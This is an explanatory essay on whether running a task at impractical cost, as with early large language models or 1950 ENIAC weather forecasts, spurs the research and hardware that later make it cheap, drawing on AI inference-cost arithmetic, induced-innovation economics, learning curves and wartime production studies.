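# Whether running something at an impractical scale leads to the research and hardware that make it practical

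## What is the claim, and what counts as impractical?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often assume that once a machine can do a task at all, however expensively, it will soon do it cheaply. On this view, the first success shows that the task is possible, and research and money then go into lowering the cost. How far this holds affects how soon ordinary people and firms can use a new AI ability. The assumption is related to an older idea in economics, induced innovation, which holds that prices and expected demand steer what people invent.

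*Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, an October 2021 post by SoerenMind on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, questioned this claim. It argued that the first AI of roughly human ability might not transform the economy right away, because running it could cost too much. Generating 750 words with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost 6 cents. If the price rose in proportion to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), a model with 1,000 times as many would cost $60 for the same length of text, about what a good human writer charges. An increase that large was plausible, since GPT-3 was itself roughly 1,000 times larger than GPT-1. SoerenMind expected efficiency gains to lower the cost and other changes, such as longer inputs, to raise it, but did not claim to know which effect would be larger.

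The first commenter to reply argued the opposite, that the surest way to get a small, fast, cheap model is to build a big, slow, expensive one first. The commenter pointed out that users of OpenAI's service already worked this way, experimenting with the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 until they had a prompt that worked, then moving the prompt to the smallest version that could handle it. The commenter also cited the board game Go as a precedent, saying, without giving figures, that programs of master strength cost more to run than human masters for only a few months in mid-2016. The reply appears to be by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who had already written in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, that it is "easier to make something efficient after it exists than before".

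### What a single use costs

The dispute turns on the difference between training and inference. Training builds a model once. Inference is running it, and somebody pays for that at every use. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, which comes to half a cent per request over a billion requests and a twentieth of a cent over ten billion. The 6 cents for 750 words stay at 6 cents however many customers turn up. For this reason Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, treats inference as the cost that can climb until an AI system stops being useful. (Redwood is an AI safety organisation.)

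Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in arithmetic operations. One commenter under SoerenMind's post estimated that GPT-3 needs about 500 billion operations per word. Training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, enough for the model to write some 630 billion words, and a popular service produces that many. *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy*, a post on how large language models spread, originally put the total cost of deployment below that of development. A February 2023 correction reversed this for the largest and most commercially successful models, which use far more compute in deployment than in development.

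These operations run on accelerators, chips specialised for one kind of calculation. Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) that was standard in 2021, can do about 624 trillion low-precision operations a second, so at full speed one chip does the arithmetic for 750 words in 0.6 seconds. Price-performance is how much computing power a dollar of hardware buys. In 2021 a customer could rent eight A100s for $11.57 an hour on a three-year contract, so a dollar bought about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

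Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given result. Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that pace, a result that takes 800 trillion operations today would take 100 trillion two years from now.

The hardware cost of a use is then a fraction:

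cost per use = operations per use ÷ operations per dollar

Better algorithms shrink the top and better price-performance raises the bottom. If each improves twofold, the cost falls fourfold.

With GPT-3's numbers, the fraction gives a cost of about 0.024 cents for the 375 trillion operations. OpenAI charged 6 cents, about 250 times as much. Commenters on SoerenMind's post found the same gap using a different method. One attributed it to OpenAI pricing far above the cost of renting the hardware, and expected competition to close most of it. At the same 250-to-1 ratio, the hardware for the hypothetical $60 article would cost 24 cents.

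The 24-cent estimate is too low because it assumes a long contract and a chip that never idles. Renting on demand cost about ten times as much per operation, according to the same thread, and chips that generate text often wait on memory. With on-demand rental and chips running at a tenth of their top speed, the article costs $24. So the article that opened the dispute could cost well under a writer's fee or close to it, depending on details unrelated to the model. A falling price is also weak evidence of technical progress by itself, because prices fall when sellers accept smaller margins too.

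### Where the threshold lies

The practicality threshold is the cost below which enough users would pay for the task. Often it is the cost of the existing alternative, such as the human writer in SoerenMind's comparison. But the first person to reply argued that a machine that merely equals a person at some task may be worth more than the person, because its owner can run many copies at once and it never retires. Likewise, they said, people would prefer a car to a horse even if the car were no faster. SoerenMind accepted the point but replied that reorganising an economy around machines would be expensive, and that the machines still lacked things such as hands. The human's wage is therefore a reasonable first guess at the threshold, but probably not an accurate one. The threshold also depends on the buyer. An advertiser who needs a million product descriptions would pay much less for each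 than a newspaper would pay for one article it needs in the next ten minutes.

Even when each use is affordable, a task can be impractical because there are too few machines to run it or because it takes too long. SoerenMind suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a transformative model would need more running copies than there are people, about eight billion, and doubted that the supercomputers of 2021 could store even one copy of a model 1,000 times the size of GPT-3. That doubt looks overstated. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at the usual precision, which fits on nine 40-gigabyte A100s, so the larger model would need about 9,000. By SoerenMind's own account, the biggest clusters of the day had tens of thousands of GPUs, enough to hold a few copies. One copy can also serve many users at once, but the broader worry about scarcity still holds because someone has to build the machines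 first. Speed is also a limit, since adding layers to a network lengthens the wait for each answer and extra chips only partly make up for it.

The argument has since returned with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, making each answer more expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that further progress will depend more and more on spending more per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that hard new tasks are expensive every time a model performs them, but argues that the fixed-capability cost, meaning the price of reaching a given level of performance, falls fast over time.

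Both statements can be true, since the newest ability can stay expensive while each older one becomes cheap. The claim is about the older abilities, so testing it means keeping the task fixed. Redwood Research makes the related point that models may use more compute because they are taking on larger tasks, for which a person would also charge more.

### The chain and its rivals

The claim has four steps, each leading to the next. First, someone demonstrates the task at a cost too high for ordinary use. Others then expect a larger payoff from cutting the cost, since they now know the task is possible and can guess who would buy it. That attracts researchers and capital, which bring the cost below the practicality threshold.

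Any step from an impractical demonstration to a practical technology can fail. A demonstration doesn't change expectations if every expert already expected the result. A firm may decide the research is not worth funding if imitators would share in the savings. And some costs come from physical limits or raw materials, which research can do little to reduce.

There is decent evidence that demonstrations in AI quickly lead others to work on the same thing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that they can do it too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months,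 some using several times less training compute. These cases are weaker evidence that the extra work makes a system practical, because a rival's copy can cost less to train and still cost too much to use.

Even where all four things happen in order, the first may not have caused the last. Suppose the cost of some task halves every year whatever anyone does. A rich laboratory will pay $10,000 to do it once, and ordinary users will pay $10. The falling cost has to pass the laboratory's limit before it reaches the users' limit, so a demonstration comes first and practicality follows, and the demonstration did nothing. If *C* is the cost at the demonstration, *P* the threshold and *h* the time in which the cost halves, the wait is

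*T* = *h* × log₂(*C* ÷ *P*)

which here gives about ten years. Now suppose the demonstration draws in enough talent to halve the cost every six months. The wait drops to five years. The demonstration deserves credit for the five years saved, and it would be a mistake to credit it with the whole thousandfold fall.

That leaves three explanations for any case in which a costly task became cheap. In the incentive explanation, the demonstration attracted research that would otherwise have gone elsewhere or come later. In the input explanation, people used the costly system itself to build the cheap one, for instance by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs. In the background-trend explanation, the cost fell as it would have without the demonstration. In the first reply to SoerenMind, the idea of reaching the small model by way of the big one is an input explanation,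 while the Go precedent and the steep "experience curves" that the commenter invoked fit all three. An experience curve is a version of the learning curve in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

Different observations would support each explanation. If the background trend made the task cheaper, its cost falls no faster after the demonstration than before it, and similar tasks that nobody has demonstrated get cheaper at the same pace. If incentives made it cheaper, the cost falls faster after the demonstration, money and people move to that task before similar ones, and groups with no access to the original system succeed anyway. The AlphaFold team fits this description fairly well. If the costly system was an input, groups that can use it reach the cheap version first, and cutting off their access slows them down.

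These tests are harder to apply in practice. A task has no price until someone can do it, so the earlier trend has to be estimated from a proxy, such as the cost of a weaker version of the task or of the computing it uses. Investors who expect a demonstration may invest early, which makes the decline in cost steepen before the demonstration happens. More than one explanation can also apply at once, since a laboratory with a strong incentive to cut costs will use the best input it has.

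### Why do algorithms keep pace with hardware?

In computing, the background trend has two parts, hardware and algorithms, and they may not be independent. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and that algorithms seemed to have improved at a similar rate, well within a factor of two. He found the similarity odd because hardware is made by huge companies with economies of scale and their own research departments, while algorithms come from many small artisans who watch and copy one another.

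Hanson took his figures from a survey that the researcher Katja Grace was preparing. Over 15 years, one production-planning benchmark became 43 million times faster to solve. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. For sparse linear systems, a common type of large equation-solving problem, hardware contributed four powers of ten over 25 years and software contributed six. For simulations of many bodies attracting one another, hardware contributed seven over 30 years and software contributed ten. Software's total gain was much larger than hardware's in each case, but growth rates depend on the powers of ten, which were within a factor of two of each other. The sample probably overstates algorithmic progress somewhat, since people like to measure progress where there has been some, and Grace's survey included physics simulations chosen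 because they had improved.

Hanson considered four possible explanations for the fast progress in both hardware and algorithms. The first was that digital technologies simply improve faster because formal reasoning helps so much in developing them, but many digital technologies do not improve this fast. The second was that better software tools speed up both fields, but people in both fields give the tools little of the credit. The third was that algorithms drive hardware without people recognizing it, but Hanson had not heard anyone say so. The fourth, that hardware drives algorithms, seemed to him to fit best.

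More computing power could improve the algorithms people use in two ways. It lets researchers try more ideas, some of which beat the old methods. Or researchers already know better methods, but these are worth using only on big machines. Suppose one method needs *n*² steps for a problem of size *n*, and another needs 1,000*n*. On a machine that can run 10,000 steps, the first handles problems of size 100 and the second only size 10, so everyone uses the first. On a machine that can run 100 million steps, the first reaches size 10,000 and the second 100,000. Users then switch to the second method, and algorithms appear to have improved sharply even though nobody has invented a new one.

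The two ways point to different explanations of falling costs. The first is closer to the input explanation, because researchers use a lot of computing to find a method that needs less. It doesn't need a famous demonstration to set it off, only researchers with more computing power than they had last year. The second is purely a background trend, because the more efficient method becomes usable once the hardware is good enough. Hanson used the hardware explanation to predict that parallel algorithms would keep improving at the old rate while step-by-step algorithms would improve more slowly, because chips had stopped getting much faster at doing one step after another but were still improving at doing many steps at once. He expected progress in algorithms to slow further when parallel hardware also slowed.

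## Does demand for a costly technology make it cheaper?

Hanson's comparison did not include demonstrations. According to the incentive explanation, they affect research by changing what people expect to earn from it. Economists have written extensively about such expectations, but nearly all of that work is about industries other than computing.

### Expensive inputs and large markets

The British economist John Hicks proposed the idea of induced innovation in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, people invent ways to use less of it. Economists have mostly applied this to wages, since rising wages give firms a reason to develop labour-saving machines. In a costly AI system the expensive input is computing, so the theory predicts more work on algorithms that need fewer operations and on chips that perform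 each operation at lower cost.

The American economist Jacob Schmookler emphasized market size instead. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) he argued that "invention is largely an economic activity", which people pursue for gain like any other. An inventor pays for the research once but earns from it on every unit sold. An improvement that saves a dollar per machine is worth $1,000 to a firm that sells a thousand machines and $1 million to one that sells a million, though the research costs both the same.

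Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, turned this into a small model of drug research. The firm with the best drug for some condition earns a profit until a rival invents a better one. Let *π* be the yearly profit, *r* the interest rate and *n* the number of better drugs that rivals invent per year. Holding the lead is then worth *π* ÷ (*r* + *n*), because a lead is worth less the sooner somebody takes it away. Firms keep adding research until its cost equals that value. If one invention takes *K* dollars of research on average, the rate of invention settles at

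*n* = *π* ÷ *K* − *r*

Suppose *K* is $500 million and interest is 5%. A market that yields $100 million a year gets a better drug about every 6.7 years, and one that yields $200 million gets one about every three years. A market that yields less than $25 million a year gets none, because the $500 million would earn more in the bank. A costly technology with few buyers may likewise have a market too small for anyone to profit from improving it. A modest increase in the expected market could then start research where there was none.

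The best-known objection to Hicks came from the Australian economist W. E. G. Salter in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960). Salter pointed out that firms want to cut their total costs, and a dollar saved on materials is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages. He therefore saw no reason why high wages should steer research towards saving labour in particular.

The usual reply is that research has to target something specific, and the payoff to each target depends on how much the firm spends on it. Suppose a job costs $80 in computing and $20 in staff time. Cutting the computing by 10% saves $8 per job, while cutting the staff time by 10% saves $2. If projects to make these two cuts cost the same, even a firm that cares only about its total costs will choose the computing project. The reply assumes that the two projects are equally hard. If researchers have already found the easy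 savings in computing, while a simple change would halve the staff time, the firm saves $10 per job by working on staff time instead. It also assumes that users have no good substitute for the expensive input. If they abandon an input when its price rises, total spending on it can fall, which reduces the reward for using it more efficiently.

David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg raised a different problem in 1979, in a review of studies that credited innovation to market demand. They complained that many of the studies treated any human need as demand. Needs are practically unlimited and most have existed for centuries, so they can't explain why an invention came when it did. High sales don't show that demand led to an invention either, since a good invention creates its own large market. Mowery and Rosenberg wanted researchers to give more weight to what science and engineering had made possible.

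Part of this objection can be answered by counting as demand only what people will pay for. Acemoglu and Linn cite the economist Michael Kremer's argument that malaria gets too little research because those who suffer from it have little money, so demand is small even though the need is enormous. Answering the rest of the objection required better evidence. Later researchers looked for changes in demand caused by something other than the technology, and some also tried to measure the state of knowledge.

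The objection has some force for demonstrations, because they change both demand and knowledge. When a laboratory shows that a task is possible, investors raise their estimate of the market, but engineers also learn which approach works. A rush of research afterwards could come from the higher expected demand or from the new knowledge.

### What a demonstration does to the payoff

Suppose a $50 million engineering project would cut the cost of running an application by 1 cent per use. If the application worked, people would use it 10 billion times, so the project would save $100 million. But nobody has made the application work yet, and investors give it a 20% chance. The expected saving is then $20 million, and the project isn't worth funding. After a successful demonstration, investors put the chance at 90%. The expected saving rises to $90 million, so the project goes ahead with the same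 engineering plan and the same cost.

As a rule, the project is worth funding when

*p* × *s* × *N* > *K*

where *p* is the chance that the application works, *s* the saving per use, *N* the number of uses and *K* now the cost of the project. With these numbers the break-even chance is 50%, and the demonstration matters only because it moves investors from one side of 50% to the other. Had they started at 60%, they would have funded the project anyway.

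They would also have funded it if the potential payoff had been larger. With 30 billion expected uses, a 20% chance is already worth $60 million. So demonstrations should matter least for the applications with the largest markets, because investors will fund those even at poor odds. Demonstrations should also matter less for research that serves many applications. If a cheaper chip would save $100 million in each of ten unproven applications, and each has a 20% chance of working, the expected saving is $200 million before any demonstration. One success among the ten raises that figure by $80 million, which may not change any decision.

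Even at 90%, the project can be a bad investment. If rivals copy the improvement and the investor keeps only half of the saving, the expected return is $45 million. The expected return is the same if the investor keeps the whole saving but the engineering has a 50% chance of failing. Investors also have less reason to pay for the improvement if they expect general progress to lower costs anyway. If that progress makes the improvement obsolete after only 4 billion of the uses, the expected return is $36 million.

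### Wright's law

Demand could also lower costs without anybody setting out to invent anything, simply because people get better at making what they make a lot of. This is the learning curve, or Wright's law. The American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported it in 1936 for the labour needed to build an airframe (an aeroplane without its engines). In symbols,

*c* = *c*₁ × *Q*^(−*b*)

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *Q* the number of units built so far and *b* a constant. Each doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). The economist Kenneth Arrow, writing in 1962, gave *b* as one third for airframes. At that rate each doubling cuts the labour by about 20%, and the eighth aeroplane takes half as much work as the first.

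Researchers have since fitted the same curve to many products. Governments have used it to justify subsidies, reasoning that if they buy enough of an expensive technology, its price will come down. This depends on whether output causes the fall in cost, which the curve alone can't establish.

To see why, take a product whose cost falls 20% a year for reasons unrelated to how much of it anyone makes. Its cumulative output happens to grow 40% a year. After *t* years the cost is 0.8^*t* of what it was and cumulative output is 1.4^*t* times what it was. Output has doubled when 1.4^*t* = 2, which gives

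*t* = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.4 = 2.06 years

By then the cost has fallen to 0.8^2.06, or 0.63. Anyone who plots cost against cumulative output will find that it fits Wright's law exactly, with a 37% fall per doubling, even though output has no effect on cost. A government that doubled its orders because of this curve would not make the technology any cheaper.

The apparent learning rate also depends on how fast output grows. If cost falls 20% a year, it will appear to fall 57% per doubling of output when output grows 20% a year, and 20% per doubling when output doubles every year.

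Including time in the regression alongside output can't separate their effects in this example, because the logarithm of cumulative output rises in a straight line over time. Real output fluctuates, but adding it into a running total smooths out most of the fluctuations.

Cause can run backwards as well. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and its cumulative output rises because its cost fell. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, combined the two problems in one model. Let *a* be the yearly rate at which cost falls by itself, *d* the rate at which demand grows for outside reasons, and *ε* the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls 1%. If the true learning exponent is *b*, a simple regression will instead find

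(*a* + *b* × *d*) ÷ (*a* × *ε* + *d*)

Suppose each doubling really cuts cost by 10%, which makes *b* about 0.15. If *a* and *d* are both 10% a year and *ε* is 1, the formula gives 0.58, and the analyst reports a fall of 33% per doubling, more than three times the true effect of experience. When Nordhaus added a time trend to regressions on real products, some of the learning estimates changed by more than a factor of ten.

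*Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (Pueyo, 2019) reports that Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested several formulas on the cost histories of 62 products. Wright's law did best, but only marginally better than a version of Moore's law in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two formulas give the same forecast whenever output grows at a steady rate, so forecasters can then use either without knowing what causes costs to fall. For the same reason, the narrow win for Wright's law is weak evidence about the cause. The forecasts differ when demand suddenly jumps, which is the case that matters for a demonstration.

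Learning also does not lower the price of raw materials. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) traces the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. Average efficiency rose more than tenfold over 80 years and then stayed at 32 to 34%. The price of coal fluctuated over the whole period with no trend, and McNerney and colleagues concluded that it sets a floor under the cost of the electricity, however cheap the plants become. Computing also has such costs, including electricity, but they matter less while chips are the larger expense.

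### Arms production in the Second World War

To measure how output affects cost, a researcher needs demand that changes sharply for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American arms production as such a case. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces bought what the fighting required.

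Output also rose and fell, which helps to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Ford started making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month in September and had cut back sharply by the next spring. The labour needed per car fell more or less continuously throughout. Lafond and colleagues take this as a sign that accumulated experience matters more than the current rate of production. But labour could also have fallen this way if it simply declined with time, so they needed many products with different production histories to tell the two explanations apart.

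They assembled three sets of data. The most detailed gives monthly labour per unit for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, drawn partly from a formerly secret handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third contains price indices for branches of the War Department. For each set, they estimated how much costs fell with experience and how much with time. The falls per doubling of experience given below are calculated from their coefficients.

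| Data | Fall per doubling, ignoring the time trend | Fall per doubling, allowing for it | Share of the total fall due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Averaged over the three, about half of the fall in cost came from experience and half from the trend. This is probably the best single answer to whether demand lowers cost, but it is rough. The researchers had to guess how much of each product factories had made before the war, and other reasonable guesses raise the trend's share to as much as 70%. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears when each branch has its own trend, although the margin of error is wide. Results also differed a lot between products. Prices rose for the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other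 common goods that factories had made in quantity for years.

In the labour data, the trend is a fall of more than 2% a month, which would cut labour per unit by nearly a quarter in a year. Manufacturing normally improves much more slowly, so a good deal of the trend must come from changes the war brought about across all factories, such as new machinery and methods that spread from one industry to another. Lafond and colleagues measure what happens when a factory makes more of one product. If demand for arms in general also drove the trend, their estimate of one half understates the effect of demand.

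The main difficulty in applying the wartime evidence to computing is that the factories made large numbers of fixed designs, as Lafond and colleagues acknowledge. Makers of AI accelerators replace their designs every year or two, and much of the improvement comes with the replacement. The nearest evidence Lafond and colleagues cite is a 1994 study of memory chips by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, who found that experience spread strongly between firms, even across borders, but that experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of seven cases. A surge in orders should therefore make current chips cheaper to manufacture, but its effect on the cost of later generations is much less certain.

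The saving also depends heavily on how many times a surge in demand doubles cumulative output. At 14% per doubling, a new kind of chip whose cumulative output grows tenfold gets 39% cheaper. If an AI application adds only 10% to the cumulative output of an established chip, the saving is 2%. A demonstration can therefore lower costs more through experience when it creates demand for something people have hardly made before.

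### Aircraft plants short of room and workers

Ethan Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, studied the same war but compared individual factories. His paper *Learning by Necessity* (2023) begins with a flaw in the older research on aircraft. The government sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver, so the better plants gained more experience. In his data, the production lines that accumulated the most output had already been more productive during the previous twelve months. Researchers who fit a conventional learning curve therefore mistake that head start for learning.

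He solved this by predicting the demand on each line from the output of other plants. For a line that made bombers, he used the number of bombers all other lines in the country produced that month. The balance between bombers, fighters and transports shifted with the fighting. In August 1943, for example, the Army Air Forces sent 376 bombers to Schweinfurt in Germany, beyond the range of their fighter escorts, and lost 60 of them. Commanders became convinced that bombers needed escorts, and the resulting demand for fighters did not depend on how efficiently any one factory built them.

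The records cover 61 plants and 83 models. When demand on a line rose by 1%, output per hour of work rose by about a third of a percent within a year, and output relative to labour and capital together rose by a similar amount. The gains were larger at plants with less spare capacity. Ilzetzki divided the plants by how intensively they used their buildings at the start of the war. For the same increase in demand, the gain in output per hour was 60% larger in the busier half than in the other half, and the gain in output relative to all inputs was twice as large.

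Experience in Wright's sense, meaning accumulated output, explains less of this than one might expect. Its effect faded quickly once Ilzetzki allowed for a line's current output, though he warns that the two move together too closely to separate with confidence. Case studies also support this. Ilzetzki (2024), in the journal version of *Learning by Necessity*, describes Boeing's Seattle plant, where labour productivity in building the B-17 bomber rose 240% between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war. The skilled craftsmen had left for the army or for supervisory jobs, and many of their replacements had never worked in a factory. Managers abolished the central stockroom, kept only eight to ten days of parts on hand and split the assembly area into small sections so that more people could work on an aeroplane at once.

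Profit does not explain these efforts well either. Under most of the contracts, the government reimbursed a firm's costs and added a fixed fee, so a firm that cut its costs mainly saved the government money. The plants were, however, short of floor space and labour. This is close to what Hicks described, although the scarcity appeared more as crowding and absent workers than as a high price.

In his *Discussion* of an early version of Ilzetzki's paper, Chodorow-Reich (2021) doubted that one can tell a more productive plant from one that is being run harder. Managers might rearrange an assembly line to fit in another crew, or pay a bonus to workers who hammer doors on faster, and it is unclear whether either change counts as higher productivity or heavier use. Ilzetzki adjusts for the number and size of the shifts. He also notes that the median plant's use of its capital peaked at the end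 of 1942 and then declined while productivity rose sharply, which is hard to explain if plants were simply being run harder. The distinction affects how long the gains last, because a rearranged line stays rearranged when orders fall, but workers may slow down if the bonuses stop.

The gains in aircraft production came with losses elsewhere. According to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, output relative to labour and capital fell by 3.7% a year across American manufacturing from 1941 to 1944. This is consistent with Ilzetzki's findings, because he compares aircraft lines with one another and so can't detect losses common to the whole economy. A surge in demand can make one product cheaper while the upheaval makes industry as a whole less efficient, and the wartime studies of weapons measure only the first effect.

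AI companies that run short of chips have the same reason as a crowded aircraft plant to get more out of what they own. They can rewrite software to serve more users per chip, which is quicker than waiting for new chips. How much they gain depends on what methods they have left to adopt. Aircraft makers could adopt the assembly lines that car makers had used for decades, which had been too expensive for the small numbers of aircraft built in peacetime. Much of the wartime gain came from this one change. It resembles Hanson's point about algorithms that people know but use only on big machines, and a company can make such a change only once.

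### New drugs and energy patents

The wartime studies concern production, whereas Acemoglu and Linn tested whether a larger market leads to new products. They used the ageing of the baby boom generation. As that generation grew older, the market for drugs used by young people shrank and the market for drugs used by middle-aged people grew. Drug research didn't cause this shift, so the test avoids the problem that good drugs create their own markets.

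They sorted drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from the late 1990s to find how much people of each age spent on each category. Holding those spending patterns fixed, they calculated how each category's potential market changed between 1970 and 2000 as population and income shifted between age groups. They then compared these changes with drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration. A 1% increase in the potential market led to about 4% more new drugs excluding generics (copies of drugs whose patents have expired), and 6% more including them. For the 442 drugs whose active ingredient was new to the American market, the increase was 4 to 6%.

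These responses look implausibly large. Acemoglu and Linn partly explain them by noting that actual spending in a category grew by about 4% when its potential market grew by 1%. The number of new drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to actual spending, as their model predicts. But the new drugs may have caused some of the extra spending, so the proportional figure is less certain than the finding that the number of new drugs rose at all.

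Drugs with new ingredients responded most strongly to the market at the time of approval and to the market five years later. Since a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, firms must have been looking 10 to 20 years ahead. They could do this because the people who will turn 50 in 2030, for example, can already be counted. Nobody can forecast the market for an unproven AI application this way, so a demonstration may be the best evidence of future demand that its investors get.

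The drug industry is a favourable case for finding that a bigger market leads to more research, partly because patents let a firm keep much of what its research earns. A method for running a neural network more cheaply often leaks out or is published. Acemoglu and Linn also counted new drugs, not whether existing ones became cheaper to make. Their result therefore supports the link between market size and research, but doesn't show whether more research lowers costs.

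Demand also seems to have less influence on research that is further from the market. In 2006, Medicare Part D began paying for older Americans' prescription drugs, which enlarged the market for the drugs they use. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) found no causal effect over the following decade on biomedical research, the science from which later drugs come. Clinical development, however, has responded to similar changes. Acemoglu and Linn cite work by Amy Finkelstein, who found that firms began more vaccine trials after policy changes made those vaccines more profitable. If computing is like medicine in this way, a costly demonstration will attract engineers who tune and adapt known methods sooner than it attracts the basic research behind new ones. Engineering and basic research are harder to separate in computing, though, because the same company often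 does both.

Energy is the closest match to Hicks's original idea, because the price of an input rose suddenly. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that includes the oil shocks, to test whether higher energy prices led to more inventions for saving or replacing energy. Mowery and Rosenberg had complained that such studies neglect the supply of ideas, so Popp also estimated how useful the existing knowledge in each field was. He did this with patent citations, because inventors cite the earlier patents they build on. Both higher energy prices and better existing knowledge increased patenting, and leaving out the quality of knowledge distorted the estimated effect of prices.

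Patents don't always lead to cheaper products, but a study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), which Acemoglu and Linn describe, tracked changes in the air conditioners sold at Sears. The typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient between 1960 and 1980, then much more efficient at about the same cost between 1980 and 1990. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins attribute the later improvement in efficiency to higher energy prices. Engineers seem to have kept improving air conditioners throughout, with energy prices changing what they worked on. Similarly, a shortage of computing could lead AI researchers to work more on efficiency and less on raising performance, without increasing the total amount of research.

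Laboratories that spend more and more on computing have the same incentive that Popp found in energy. The comparison is imperfect because energy became expensive when its price rose, while AI systems are expensive because they use so much computing, even though the price of a given amount has mostly fallen. Popp's result also implies that the incentive alone is not enough, since the same rise in energy prices produced fewer inventions where existing knowledge was poor.

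## How did tasks outside AI go from impractical to routine?

Studies of aircraft plants, drug approvals and patents each test one part of the claim. Testing the whole claim requires following a single task from its first success to everyday use. Weather forecasting by computer, genome sequencing and ray tracing (a way of drawing realistic pictures) have all become routine. Computing on encrypted data has become thousands of times faster since researchers first managed it, but few people use it yet.

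### Weather forecasting

The atmosphere obeys known physical equations, so anyone who measures today's weather can in principle calculate tomorrow's. The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand during the First World War, while serving with an ambulance unit in France. In *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922), he recalled that the calculations for two columns of air took him "the best part of six weeks". He estimated that 64,000 people calculating together could keep pace with the weather of the whole globe. His answer was also badly wrong, according to *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction* by NOAA, the agency that runs the US weather service. Richardson had estimated how much labor the task would take without showing that anyone could do it, and nobody succeeded for almost thirty years.

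In 1946 the mathematician John von Neumann obtained US Navy money for a weather project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he was also building a computer. The computer was late, so in March 1950 a team of five meteorologists began using the ENIAC, which the US Army had commissioned to calculate artillery tables. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) describes how they worked for 33 days and nights and produced four 24-hour forecasts, each of which took about 24 hours to compute. *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann, 1950) reports that the team was "just able to keep pace with the weather". The team spent much of the time handling punch cards, of which it produced about 100,000.

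A forecast that arrives at the same time as the weather is useless, so forecasting had to be fast as well as affordable to be practical. The table shows how the time fell. The 1955 figure comes from Shuman (1979), in *Weather Prediction*. The phone figure comes from *Forecasts by PHONIAC*, in which Lynch and Lynch (2008) reran one of the 1950 forecasts on a phone.

| Date | Machine | Time for a 24-hour forecast |
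|---|---|---|
| 1950 | ENIAC | about 24 hours |
| 1952 | Von Neumann's Princeton computer | about 5 minutes |
| 1955 | IBM 701, with about 13 times as many grid points | 45 to 60 minutes |
| 2008 | Laptop | 0.03 seconds |
| 2008 | Nokia 6300 mobile phone | under 1 second |

The fall in computing time from 24 hours to 5 minutes made the method practical, and the ENIAC forecasts can't have caused it. Von Neumann had begun designing the Princeton computer in 1946, before the ENIAC forecasts were run. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) describes that machine as a tool for the kind of calculations that nuclear weapons design required. Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann thought a well-drilled team could have cut the time on the ENIAC to 12 hours, so practice would have helped much less than the new machine did.

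The forecasts changed what weather services were willing to pay for, even though they were not especially good. The team called one of the four "uniformly poor". Lynch later compared all four with a modern reconstruction of the weather in early 1949. On a score of how well a forecast predicts pressure patterns, three of them clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change, but on simpler measures of error they mostly did not. Meteorologists were impressed because the equation was so crude that few had expected it to work at all.

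The heads of the Weather Bureau and of the Air Force and Navy weather services agreed to set up a joint forecasting unit, with each service providing a third of the staff and money. It opened in July 1954 and by the summer of 1955 was issuing computer forecasts twice a day. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) reports that the early results were disappointing and that the computer began to outperform human forecasters only around 1960. The services had paid for about five years of forecasts that were no better than the ones they already had. They would probably have been slower to fund them without a working example.

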